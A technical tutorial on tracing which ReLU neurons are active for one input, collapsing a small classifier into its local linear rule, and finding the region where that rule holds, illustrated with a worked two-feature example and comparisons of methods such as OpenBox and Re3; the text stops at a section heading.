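# How to trace the active ReLU neurons on one input and read a small classifier's decision from them

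## ReLU neurons, activation patterns and linear regions

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers that describe an object, called features, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in a scanned digit, or a loan applicant's income and debts. One or more hidden layers sit between the features and the scores, and each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The weights and biases no longer change after training, so the trained classifier is a fixed function.

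A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its pre-activation if that is positive and zero otherwise, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active, or on, when its pre-activation is positive, and inactive, or off, otherwise. An input's activation pattern lists the states of all hidden neurons for that input, layer by layer, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

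Without these switches, the whole network would collapse into one weighted sum of its features. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) made an early case for building deep networks from ReLUs in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They observed that each input activates a subset of the neurons and that the computation on this subset is linear. For a small classifier, a person can write out in full which neurons were active and the linear rule they add up to.

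### A network small enough to check by hand

The example network has two features, x1 and x2, three neurons in its first hidden layer, two in its second, and two classes, A and B:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h3 = ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2 − 1)

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 1)
g2 = ReLU(−2·h1 + h2 + h3 − 1)

A = g1 − g2
B = −g1 + 2·g2 + 1
```

This network is untrained, and its weights are small whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The margin is the score of one class minus the score of the other. Here it is A − B = 2·g1 − 3·g2 − 1, and the network predicts A when the margin is positive and B when it is negative.

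For the input (2, 1), the first-layer pre-activations are 2 − 1 = 1 for h1, 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 for h2, and −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 for h3. So h1 outputs 1, h2 outputs 2, and h3 is off and outputs 0. In the second layer, g1 has pre-activation 1 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 2 and is on, while g2 has −2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = −1 and is off. The scores are A = 2 and B = −1, so the margin is 3 and the prediction is A. The activation pattern is (1,1,0 | 1,0), where the bar separates the two layers.

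### Why fixed switches leave a linear function

For a neuron that is on, the ReLU does nothing at all. At (2, 1) that allows h1 to stand simply as x1 − x2 and h2 as x1 + x2 − 1, with h3 as the constant 0. Substituting these into g1 gives

(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 0 − 1 = 2·x1 − 2.

g1 is on, so its output is this same expression, and g2 is off, so its output is 0. Hence A = 2·x1 − 2 and B = −2·x1 + 3, and the margin is 4·x1 − 5, which at x1 = 2 is again 3. As long as the pattern stays (1,1,0 | 1,0), changing x2 has no effect on either score, which is hard to see from the list of weights. Both h1 and h2 depend on x2, but the two dependences cancel in g1.

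The argument holds for a network of any size. In *Deep ReLU Programming*, Hinz and van de Geer (2021) replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 if the neuron is active and by 0 if it is not. These multipliers are constant when the activation pattern is fixed, so each layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants. A chain of such layers is a function of the same kind, so the network reduces to a single weight matrix and bias, which is the local linear rule. (Strictly, a function with an added constant is affine, but most of this literature calls it "linear", which is harmless here.)

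Conventions differ on whether a neuron with a pre-activation of exactly zero is active. Hinz and van de Geer count it as inactive and admit that the choice is arbitrary, while Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, count it as active. In the example network, the input (1, 1) puts every neuron except h2 exactly at zero, so its pattern is (0,1,0 | 0,0) if zero counts as inactive and (1,1,1 | 1,1) if it counts as active. The patterns differ in four of the five neurons but give the same scores, A = 0 and B = 1, because a pre-activation of zero stays zero whether it is multiplied by one or by zero. The convention therefore determines which region a border point belongs to but doesn't affect the output. Everything below counts zero as inactive.

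### Convex regions with bent borders

All the inputs that share one activation pattern form an activation region. For the pattern (1,1,0 | 1,0), an input belongs to the region when it meets five conditions, one per neuron:

```
h1 on:    x1 − x2 > 0
h2 on:    x1 + x2 − 1 > 0
h3 off:   −x1 + 2·x2 − 1 ≤ 0
g1 on:    2·x1 − 2 > 0
g2 off:   −x1 + 3·x2 − 2 ≤ 0
```

Each condition holds on one side of a straight line, which is a half-plane. A half-plane is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and the overlap of convex sets is also convex, so the region is convex. The conditions on g1 and g2 are linear in x1 and x2 only because the conditions above them fix the first-layer states. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove the general case in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* by going through the network layer by layer in the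 same way. Inside a region defined by the earlier layers, each neuron of the next layer has a pre-activation that is linear in the input, so it cuts the region along a straight line, or a hyperplane if there are more than two features, into two convex parts. The proof covers any piecewise linear activation function.

In the first layer, the boundary between active and inactive is the line x1 = x2 for h1, x1 + x2 = 1 for h2, and 2·x2 − x1 = 1 for h3. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a classical count by which n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Three lines therefore make at most 7 pieces, but three neurons have 8 on/off combinations, so at least one combination can never occur.

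The impossible pattern is (1,0,1), because h2 must be on whenever h1 and h3 are both on. If h1 and h3 are on, then x1 > x2 and 2·x2 > x1 + 1. Together these give 2·x2 > x2 + 1, so x2 is above 1, and x1 is too. Their sum therefore exceeds 2, which makes the pre-activation of h2 greater than 1.

Each of the seven remaining first-layer patterns gives g1 and g2 their own linear pre-activations:

| h1, h2, h3 | Pre-activation of g1 | Pre-activation of g2 | States of g1, g2 that occur |
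|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | 0,0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | x1 − x2 − 1 | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1 | 0,0 and 1,0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x1 + x2 − 2 | x1 + x2 − 2 | 0,0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 1 | −x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | 0,0 and 0,1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2·x1 − 2 | −x1 + 3·x2 − 2 | 0,0 and 1,0 and 1,1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3·x1 − 3·x2 | 3·x2 − 3 | 0,0 and 0,1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4·x1 − 4·x2 | −2·x1 + 5·x2 − 3 | 1,1 |

The g2 column shows why borders in the second layer bend. g2 switches where its pre-activation is zero, and the expression for that pre-activation changes from row to row. Where only h3 is on, the border of g2 is the line −x1 + 2·x2 = 2. From left to right, the border follows this line to (0, 1), where h2 turns on, and then runs along x2 = 1. At (1, 1), h3 turns off and h1 turns on, and the border continues along −x1 + 3·x2 = 2. So g2 has one border made of three straight pieces, and both bends lie on lines where first-layer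 neurons switch.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, a border can bend only where it meets a border from an earlier layer. Within each region of the earlier layers, it is a single flat piece. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* with a network of three hidden layers of four neurons each. The second-layer borders bend where they meet first-layer lines, and the third-layer borders bend where they meet borders from either earlier layer. Hinz and van de Geer show the same effect with only three neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second. The second-layer border in their example is "a line with two kinks".

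### Twelve patterns, seven linear regions

Five neurons, each on or off, have 2^5 = 32 conceivable patterns, and the last column of the table contains 12 of them. Four of the missing 20 include the impossible first-layer pattern (1,0,1). The other 16 combine a possible first-layer pattern with a second-layer pattern that cannot occur with it. For example, (1,1,0 | 0,1) requires g2 to be on and g1 to be off. g2 is on only if 3·x2 exceeds x1 + 2. Since x2 is below x1 there, x1 must then exceed 1, which turns g1 on as well. Networks normally have fewer regions than conceivable patterns. The toy network of Sudjianto and colleagues has six hidden neurons and so 64 conceivable patterns, but their choice of weights yields 22 regions.

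The 12 patterns give only seven different rules for computing the scores. In six of the patterns, g1 and g2 are both off, so the scores are A = 0 and B = 1 whatever the input. For example, the input (0, 0) has the pattern (0,0,0 | 0,0) and the input (0.3, 0.9) has (0,1,1 | 0,0). Two first-layer neurons differ between them, but this doesn't affect the scores, and both inputs get class B with a margin of −1. The six activation regions border on one another, so together they form one linear region, which is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function plus a constant. Each of the other six patterns has its own rule, so there are 12 activation regions and 7 linear regions, and two inputs with different patterns may still go through the same calculation.

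Hanin and Rolnick complained that the literature often conflates activation regions with linear regions. They also identified what happens here, which is that many activation regions merge into a single linear region when every ReLU in a layer outputs zero. There are always at least as many activation regions as linear regions. Merging can also produce a region that isn't convex. The merged region in the example network is convex, but Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a six-neuron network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) for inputs (x, y). Its output equals −y exactly where y ≤ max(0, x), and that set is not convex because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5).

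Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in earlier papers. Their small network has seven regions if every activation pattern counts as one, five if regions without area are excluded, and four or three under the remaining definitions. A region count therefore means little without its definition.

Some of the standard statements are too strong for a network like the example. A theorem by Raghu and colleagues says that the network computes a different linear function on each activation region, but six of the 12 regions above contradict it. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) instead assume that two activation regions whose patterns differ in one neuron never share a slope. They describe this as true for all weights outside a set of measure zero, that is, for practically any randomly drawn weights.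 But the regions (0,0,0 | 0,0) and (1,0,0 | 0,0) differ only in h1 and both have slope zero. A small change to the weights does not alter this, because the pre-activations of g1 and g2 stay below zero over most of both regions. Hanin and Rolnick claim only that most activation regions generically lie in different linear regions, which looks like the safer wording. Such exceptions may rarely matter in a wide network, since a whole layer has to be inactive, but they occur easily when a layer has only two neurons.

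### Where the idea came from

Researchers first counted linear regions to explain why depth helps. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that, as networks grow, deep ones can divide their input space into many more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of hidden neurons. A year later, Montúfar and colleagues strengthened the result so that it held for networks with a moderate number of layers. They also stated that a network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N linear regions, because each region corresponds to a pattern of active neurons. This limit gives the figure of 32 above. Their paper described how to start from one input, track which linear piece each layer uses, and recover the weight matrix that applies there. They used this to visualise what hidden neurons respond to, and it is essentially the method for tracing a single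 decision.

Raghu and colleagues defined an activation pattern as a string with one entry for every neuron in the network. They proved that with m input features and n hidden layers of k neurons each, the number of patterns grows no faster than k^(mn). This bounds the maximum over all choices of weights, but Hanin and Rolnick found that trained networks stay far below that maximum.

### Two meanings of "path"

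Writers on ReLU networks use the word "path" to mean either the whole pattern of active and inactive neurons or a chain of connections through the network. Glorot and colleagues use both senses within a few lines. They use the first when they write that the network's only non-linearity comes from "path selection" by neurons being active or not, and the second when they write that gradients flow well along the active paths of neurons.

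A decision path is the activation pattern read in order as the results of a series of tests, such as whether x1 − x2 > 0 and whether x1 + x2 − 1 > 0. For (2, 1), the five results are on, on, off, on, off, and they can label the turns taken down a tree. Every input has exactly one decision path, which includes both the on and off results.

A route is a chain of connections from a feature, through one neuron in each hidden layer, to a class score, for instance from x2 through h1 and g1 to A. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) use paths in this sense in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, where they write the network's output matrix in terms of active paths. An input usually has many open routes, and an inactive neuron closes every route through it. The example network has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 routes. At (2, 1), h3 and g2 are off, which leaves 8 routes open, 4 to each class.

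## Recording the active neurons and computing the linear rule they select

A single pass of an input through the network supplies everything that a trace needs. Substituting expressions by hand, as in the derivation of 2·x1 − 2 for g1, becomes tedious beyond a few neurons, but a short loop does the same work with matrices. At each hidden layer, the loop stores the pre-activations, turns them into states, and updates a running formula for the layer's outputs in terms of the original features:

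```
a = x                      outputs of the current layer
M = identity, c = 0        running formula: a = M·x + c

for each hidden layer with weights W and biases b:
    z = W·a + b                       store the pre-activations
    s = 1 where z > 0, otherwise 0    store the states
    S = diagonal matrix with s on its diagonal
    M = S·W·M
    c = S·(W·c + b)
    a = S·z

scores  = W_out·a + b_out
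weights = W_out·M
bias    = W_out·c + b_out

check: weights·x + bias = scores
```

The diagonal matrix S is the mask. Multiplying by it keeps the row of every active neuron and replaces the row of every inactive neuron with zeros. The mask has to act on the biases as well as the weights, because an inactive neuron passes on neither. For L hidden layers, the loop amounts to these two formulas:

```
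weights = W_out·S_L·W_L· … ·S_2·W_2·S_1·W_1

bias    = b_out
        + W_out·S_L·b_L
        + W_out·S_L·W_L·S_(L−1)·b_(L−1)
        + …
        + W_out·S_L·W_L· … ·S_2·W_2·S_1·b_1
```

Sudjianto and colleagues derive the linear rule for networks of any depth. Each bias is multiplied by every mask and weight matrix that comes after it. If a whole layer is off, as in six of the example network's patterns, its mask contains only zeros, so the rule's weights are all zero and only the biases of later layers contribute to the scores.

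### The trace at (2, 1)

In matrix form, the example network is

```
W_1 =  1  −1     b_1 =  0
       1   1           −1
      −1   2           −1

W_2 =  1   1  −2     b_2 = −1
      −2   1   1           −1

W_out =  1  −1     b_out = 0
        −1   2             1
```

The pattern at (2, 1) is (1,1,0 | 1,0), so S_1 has the diagonal 1, 1, 0 and sets the third row of W_1 and b_1 to zero. Multiplying the result by W_2 and adding b_2 gives 2·x1 − 2 for g1 and −x1 + 3·x2 − 2 for g2. S_2 has the diagonal 1, 0 and sets g2 to zero. After the output layer, class A has weights (2, 0) and bias −2, and class B has weights (−2, 0) and bias 3.

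At (2, 1), this rule gives scores of 2 for A and −1 for B, matching the ordinary pass. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the margin rule 4·x1 − 5, which equals 3 at this input, the same margin as before.

In the margin rule, the feature x1 contributes 4·2 = 8, x2 contributes 0·1 = 0, and the biases contribute −5. The −5 consists of −1 from the output biases, −2 from the bias of g1, and −2 from the bias of h2, which acts through g1. The biases of h3 and g2 contribute nothing because both neurons are off.

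A hidden neuron has a contribution too, which is its output multiplied by the amount that the margin changes per unit of that output while all states stay fixed. The full trace is then:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | State | Output | Margin change per unit of output | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 2 | on | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| h3 | −1 | off | 0 | −4 | 0 |
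| g1 | 2 | on | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| g2 | −1 | off | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Within a layer, the contributions plus the later biases equal the margin. The first layer gives 2 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 3, and the second gives 4 − 1 = 3. Adding contributions across layers would count some of them twice, since the 4 at g1 already includes what h1 and h2 passed on.

### Gradients, and the biases they leave out

Away from the borders between regions, the collapsed weights are the gradient of the scores with respect to the features. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, multiplies the same masks and weight matrices, starting from the output. Any library with automatic differentiation can therefore compute the weights without a hand-written loop. As Armenta (2026) notes in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, computing the full gradient takes one backward pass per class, while the gradient of the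 margin alone takes only one.

The bias is then the scores minus weights·x. With this bias, weights·x + bias equals the scores at x even if the weights are wrong, so checking the rule at x can't reveal an error in the weights. A second input with the same pattern can test them. At (3, 1), for example, the pattern is still (1,1,0 | 1,0), and the rule predicts a margin of 4·3 − 5 = 7. An ordinary pass gives A = 4 and B = −3, which is also a margin of 7.

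Multiplying each gradient entry by the value of its feature gives the feature contributions, a quantity known in the literature as gradient times input. Armenta puts these products and one column for the biases into a "knowledge matrix", whose rows add up exactly to the scores. For the example at (2, 1) it has two rows, and their difference is the margin:

| | x1 | x2 | Biases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
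| A | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| A − B | 8 | 0 | −5 | 3 |

The split itself is older. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the output of a ReLU network equals the gradient times the input plus, for every bias, the gradient with respect to that bias times the bias. Without biases, only the gradient times the input remains, and doubling the input doubles the output. They also proved that a list with one number per feature cannot, in general, both stay constant within a linear region and allow the output to be recovered, because a linear rule on d features has d + 1 parameters.

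Leaving out the biases can change the predicted class. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) uses the masked product to look for training labels that influenced a prediction, and writes the local model as weights times input, with no bias term. This is correct if the biases are included as weights on a constant input of 1. Applied directly to the example network, however, the formula gives the wrong class at (1.2, 0.5), where the pattern is again (1,1,0 | 1,0). It gives a margin of 4.8, which favours A, but the biases contribute −5, so the true margin is −0.2 and the network predicts B.

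When g1 and g2 are both off, x1 and x2 contribute nothing, and the classifier chooses B because of its output bias of 1. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls this kind of case gradient saturation and notes that the influence of the biases depends on the activation pattern. An all-zero list of feature contributions therefore isn't an error, but the features still matter, because their values put the input in the region where both neurons are off.

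Contributions also depend on where a feature's zero is. If we record t = x1 − 2 instead of x1, the margin rule becomes 4·t + 3. The weight is still 4, but for the same object the feature now contributes 0 and the biases contribute 3. A feature whose value is zero always contributes zero, however large its weight. A contribution therefore compares the feature's value with zero, and is only as meaningful as zero is for that feature.

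Integrated gradients, a common alternative, explicitly compares the input with a chosen baseline by averaging the gradient along the straight line between them. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the example network's gradient is (0, 0) for the first half, which lies in the flat region, and (4, 0) for the second. The average for x1 is 2, so its attribution is 2·2 = 4, half of the 8 above. This accounts for the rise in the margin from −1 to 3. The attribution is legitimate, but it mixes the rules of the regions along the line. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which three inputs share the local rule 3·x1 + x2, but integrated gradients ranks x1 above x2 for one, below it for another and level with it for the third. Gradient times input, with the biases listed separately, is better suited to tracing a single rule.

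### State, output or contribution

The states are enough to compute the rule, but they don't show how strong each neuron is. A neuron's raw output is not a reliable measure of strength either, because its scale is arbitrary. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, h1 outputs 10 at (2, 1) instead of 1, because ReLU(10·z) = 10·ReLU(z). g1 and g2 still receive the same values as before, so the network computes the same function for every input. But h2 still outputs 2, so ranking the neurons by raw output would now put h1 above h2 instead of below it.

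Rescaling doesn't change the state of h1, because multiplying its pre-activation by a positive factor keeps the sign the same. Its contribution doesn't change either, since the margin now changes by 0.2 per unit of output and 10·0.2 is still 2. Similarly, Armenta proves that renumbering or rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change the knowledge matrix, which depends only on the function that the network computes around the input.

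Neuron contributions can change even when the function doesn't. If two identical copies replace h2, each with outgoing weights half as large as the original's, the function stays the same, but each copy contributes 2 instead of 4. A trained network with redundant neurons can spread one large effect over many small entries in the trace, so a neuron's low rank by contribution is weak evidence that the computation it takes part in is unimportant.

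Outputs are still useful within one fixed network. In Armenta's own test on AlexNet, an image classifier, five of six detectors of adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause a wrong prediction) worked better on the outputs of the last hidden layer than on knowledge matrices. A detector that learns from one network's outputs can adapt to their scale, but a person comparing two neurons in a trace has no scale to judge them by. It makes sense to record the pre-activations, from which the states and outputs can be computed, and to rank neurons by contribution.

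### Pre-activations near zero

The convention for exact zeros doesn't affect the scores, but it can change the rule a lot. If the four neurons that are at zero for the input (1, 1) count as inactive, the margin rule is the constant −1. If they count as active, the rule is 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8, which also equals −1 at that point. The feature contributions read from the trace are therefore 0 and 0 under the first convention, and 14 and −23 under the second. Neither result is wrong, because the input lies on a border where several rules meet and the gradient doesn't exist.

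Rounding can produce exact zeros that would otherwise be rare. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, varied the derivative that backpropagation uses for a ReLU at exactly zero, which in theory should hardly matter. On a range of image classifiers, this considerably changed the result of backpropagation about half of the time with 32-bit numbers and every time with 16-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, the effect disappeared. A small classifier performs far fewer operations than the largest of their networks, so it is less likely to produce a spurious zero, but running the trace in 64 bits takes almost no extra compute.

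Higher precision doesn't help when an input is exactly on a border, or so close to one that rounding determines the sign. The record should flag a neuron like that and include the rules for both of its states. The size of the pre-activation is a poor guide to how close the border is, because it also changes when the neuron is rescaled. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, divide it by the length of the neuron's weight vector to measure boundary distances.

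### Batch normalisation, convolution and pooling

Real classifiers often contain other kinds of layers. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each pre-activation z, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, so an input's scores depend on which other inputs happen to be in the batch with it, and no rule for the single input exists. After training, the layer switches to evaluation mode and uses stored averages. It is then a fixed linear step,

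γ·(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)·z + (β − γ·μ/σ),

which merges into the weights and bias of the layer before it. Where the normalisation comes before the ReLU, the state has to come from the normalised value. With μ = 2, σ = γ = 1 and β = 0, a pre-activation of 1 turns into −1, and the neuron is off.

The stored averages act as additional biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters, so a trace that collects only the parameters labelled "bias" may miss most of the total bias. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the implementation of their image method, FullGrad, drops the bias terms of the fully connected layers, so its picture does not add up to the score even though the underlying decomposition does.

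A convolution applies one small set of weights at many positions of an image. It is linear, so it can be written as a large weight matrix with repeated entries, and each position of each filter is a neuron with its own state. The filters' biases repeat in the same way. Average pooling is also linear. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, is not linear, but it can be traced by also recording which value was largest. Armenta represents this choice by a selection matrix with a single 1 in each row, which is included in the product in the same way as a mask. The rule stays the same as long as the same values are largest and the same neurons are active.

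### Why smooth activations have no exact version

A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1 and stays constant until the neuron switches on or off. The slope of a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, changes with its input, as does the slope of GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A network of sigmoid or GELU neurons therefore has no regions where a single linear rule holds, and no pattern of active neurons that selects one.

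A linear expression can still give the right output at one input. For a GELU neuron with pre-activation z = 1, the output is about 0.84 and the slope about 1.08. Srinivas and Fleuret use the slope and treat the remainder as an implicit bias, which gives 1.08·z − 0.24. Armenta describes a construction that uses the ratio of output to pre-activation, which gives 0.84·z. Both return 0.84 at z = 1. At z = 2, where GELU outputs 1.95, they return 1.92 and 1.68. For an active ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1, so both approaches give the same expression, which stays exact until the neuron switches off.

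Another option is to call a smooth neuron active above some threshold. Kim and colleagues do this for sigmoid and tanh and describe it as an approximation. With GELU, a neuron with a pre-activation of −0.5 would count as off although it outputs about −0.15. Such a pattern may be good enough to judge whether two inputs are similar, but the masked product it selects won't reproduce the scores.

### OpenBox

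In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) turned the collapsed-weight formula into an explanation method called OpenBox. It covers any activation function made of straight pieces, each with a slope and an intercept. A neuron's state is the number of the piece its input falls on. A ReLU has two pieces, with slopes 0 and 1 and both intercepts 0. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant, which replaces the 0 in the mask.

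For a given input, OpenBox reports the rows of the collapsed weight matrix as the "decision features" of the classes. To describe the network more broadly, it goes through the training data, computes each example's pattern, and stores a linear rule for each new pattern. In one experiment, a network with 784 pixel inputs and hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons learned to tell ankle boots from bags on 8,000 images. The images produced only 78 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns, so 78 linear rules covered the whole set.

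On 600 test images from each of two such tasks, the stored rules gave the same predictions as the networks. The algebra guarantees this agreement, so the comparison is a test of the code. For about half of the images, the decision features had the same directions as those of the image's nearest neighbour, mostly because the two images shared a region. For the other half, the directions differed, so an exact explanation can change quickly between similar inputs.

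Exact weights can also be hard to read. On the harder task of telling coats from pullovers, the decision features were cluttered with fine detail. Training the network with non-negative, sparse weights produced features that highlighted the collar and breast of the coat, while test accuracy fell only from 0.868 to 0.867. The clearer features came from changing the network, and further processing of the original trace would not have produced them.

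### Re3

ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), a tool by Barua and colleagues, analyzes one input at a time. Its main algorithm loops over the samples. For each sample, a second algorithm records the active neurons and collapses the network into the weights and bias of a linear rule. As in this report, a neuron at zero counts as inactive. A third algorithm multiplies the weights by the feature values to get contributions to the scores, then converts these into contributions to the class probabilities. A fourth groups the samples by region. Barua and colleagues use the results to count regions, draw flow diagrams of single decisions, and compare Re3 with the explanation methods LIME and SHAP.

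They tested it on networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, two layers of 8 and 4, and three layers of 16, 8 and 4. The tabular datasets were:

| Dataset | Samples | Features used | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 3 species |
| Wheat seeds | 210 | 7 | 3 varieties |
| Phone motion sensors | 31,991 | 6 | standing, walking |
| US diabetes survey | 253,680 | 16 | diabetes, no diabetes |
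| Spambase e-mails | 4,601 | 57 | spam, not spam |

Four-fifths of each dataset was used for training and the rest for testing, and test accuracy was above 80%. Standardising the continuous features set their training averages to zero, so each contribution measures the effect of a feature's departure from its average under the local rule.

The experiments also used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Some networks took the 784 raw pixels as input. In others, convolutional layers first reduced the image to 128 features, and Re3 treated those layers as fixed preprocessing. For these networks, the linear rule is exact in the 128 features, but the features have no obvious meaning to a reader. Tracing them back to pixels would also require the masks of the convolutional layers.

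Barua and colleagues say their method needs less computation than OpenBox, which they list as enumerating every region. That is unfair to OpenBox, whose closed form needs only one input and whose algorithm stores only the patterns that occur in the training data. By Chu and colleagues' count, finding the pattern and the rule for one e-mail in the 16-8-4 network takes 10,816 multiplications, which is negligible on any computer. The 2026 paper gives its running time as O(L·h·d). If L is the number of layers, h their width and d the number of features, this is too low for the matrix products it describes, since multiplying an h-by-h matrix by an h-by-d matrix takes h²·d multiplications. The difference does not matter in practice for networks this small. Re3's additions to the older formula are the contributions, neuron statistics and region summaries.

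### From scores to probabilities

Classifiers usually report probabilities, which the softmax function computes by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probability of A depends only on the margin m and equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)). At (2, 1) the margin is 3 and the probability of A is 0.953.

Re3 converts score contributions with the derivative of the softmax. If p_c is the probability of class c and M_c is a feature's contribution to its score, the feature's contribution to the probability is

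p_c · (M_c − Σ_k p_k·M_k),

where the sum is the probability-weighted average of that feature's contributions over all classes. For two classes, this reduces to p_A·p_B times the contribution to the margin. At (2, 1) the factor is 0.953·0.047 ≈ 0.045, so x1 contributes 0.36, x2 contributes 0 and the biases contribute −0.23.

These probability contributions are first-order approximations, although Barua and colleagues describe them as exact. The derivative is exact at that one input, but it is not a constant factor because the softmax is curved. The three contributions add up to 0.14, which is neither the probability of 0.953 nor its distance of 0.453 from an even split. The approximation also fails to predict the probability at another input. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 1) stays within the region and raises the margin by exactly 4. Using the derivative, the probability should rise by 0.18 to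 1.13, which is impossible. The true probability rises from 0.953 to 0.999.

The factor p_A·p_B also shrinks as either probability approaches 1. At (3, 1), x1 contributes 12 to the margin instead of 8, but its contribution to the probability drops from 0.36 to 0.01. Averaging probability contributions over many inputs therefore gives the most weight to the inputs whose probabilities are closest to 0.5.

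Working with scores avoids these problems, and *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) does so, following an earlier suggestion by Simonyan and colleagues. As long as the activation pattern stays the same, putting a new feature value into the margin rule and applying the softmax to the result still gives the exact effect on the probability.

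## Finding how far the rule holds and what would change the decision

The margin rule 4·x1 − 5 is exact at (2, 1) and at every other input with the pattern (1,1,0 | 1,0). The pre-activations show where that pattern ends, which anyone needs to know before using the rule to answer a what-if question, such as how low x1 can go before the class changes.

### From states to inequalities

The loop that computes the rule needs very little extra work to find the region as well. Just before it applies a layer's mask, it can write that layer's pre-activations as a formula in the original features:

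```
C = W·M,  d = W·c + b         now z = C·x + d

for each neuron j in the layer:
    if on:   store  C_j·x + d_j > 0
    if off:  store  C_j·x + d_j ≤ 0
```

Here C_j is the row of C for neuron j. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) collects the inequalities this way during the same forward pass that produces the linear rule. The list grows with the number of neurons, not the number of possible patterns.

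For neurons beyond the first layer, the coefficients to use are the neuron's row of C, not its own weights. At (2, 1), the row of C for g2 is (−1, 3), which applies to x1 and x2. The weights of g2 are (−2, 1, 1), which apply to the outputs of h1, h2 and h3.

### Removing the inequalities that do no work

Two of the five inequalities at (2, 1) are redundant, meaning that the others imply them. A linear program can detect this by finding the largest value a linear expression can take while a set of linear inequalities holds. Standard software solves linear programs quickly.

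To test the inequality for h3, −x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 1, we leave it out and maximise −x1 + 2·x2 subject to the other four. The maximum is 1, at the corner (1, 1). The other inequalities therefore never let the expression exceed its limit, and the condition on h3 can go. The condition on h1 fails the same test. For g2, on the other hand, −x1 + 3·x2 can grow without limit once its own inequality is gone, so that inequality has to stay. (Linear programs do not distinguish > from ≥, but this affects only points exactly on a border.)

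Three inequalities remain:

```
x1 > 1                 from g1
x1 + x2 > 1            from h2
3·x2 ≤ x1 + 2          from g2
```

This case is small enough to confirm the result by hand. The last inequality gives x2 ≤ (x1 + 2)/3, which is below x1 whenever x1 > 1, so h1 must be on. It also gives 2·x2 ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3, which is below x1 + 1 whenever x1 > 1, so h3 must be off. The region is a wedge with corners at (1, 0) and (1, 1) that extends right without bound.

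Redundant inequalities have to be removed one at a time. If a network contains two identical copies of a neuron, each copy's inequality is redundant given the other's, but deleting both at once would delete a real border. A neuron whose inequality is redundant can still matter to the decision. For example, h1 contributes 2 to the margin at (2, 1), but its inequality is redundant because another neuron always switches before h1 does, except at the corner (1, 1), where both switch at the same time.

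So far the inequalities describe where the rule holds, and part of that region belongs to class B. Adding the condition for class A, 4·x1 − 5 > 0, makes x1 > 1 redundant and replaces it with x1 > 1.25:

```
x1 > 1.25
x1 + x2 > 1
3·x2 ≤ x1 + 2
```

Every input that meets these three conditions gets class A, but the network also assigns class A in other regions. For example, it assigns class A to (1, −1), which breaks the first two conditions, and to (2, 1.4), which breaks the third, with margins of 1 and 2.4. So "A because x1 > 1.25" does not imply "not A if x1 ≤ 1.25".

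### "Why" explanations

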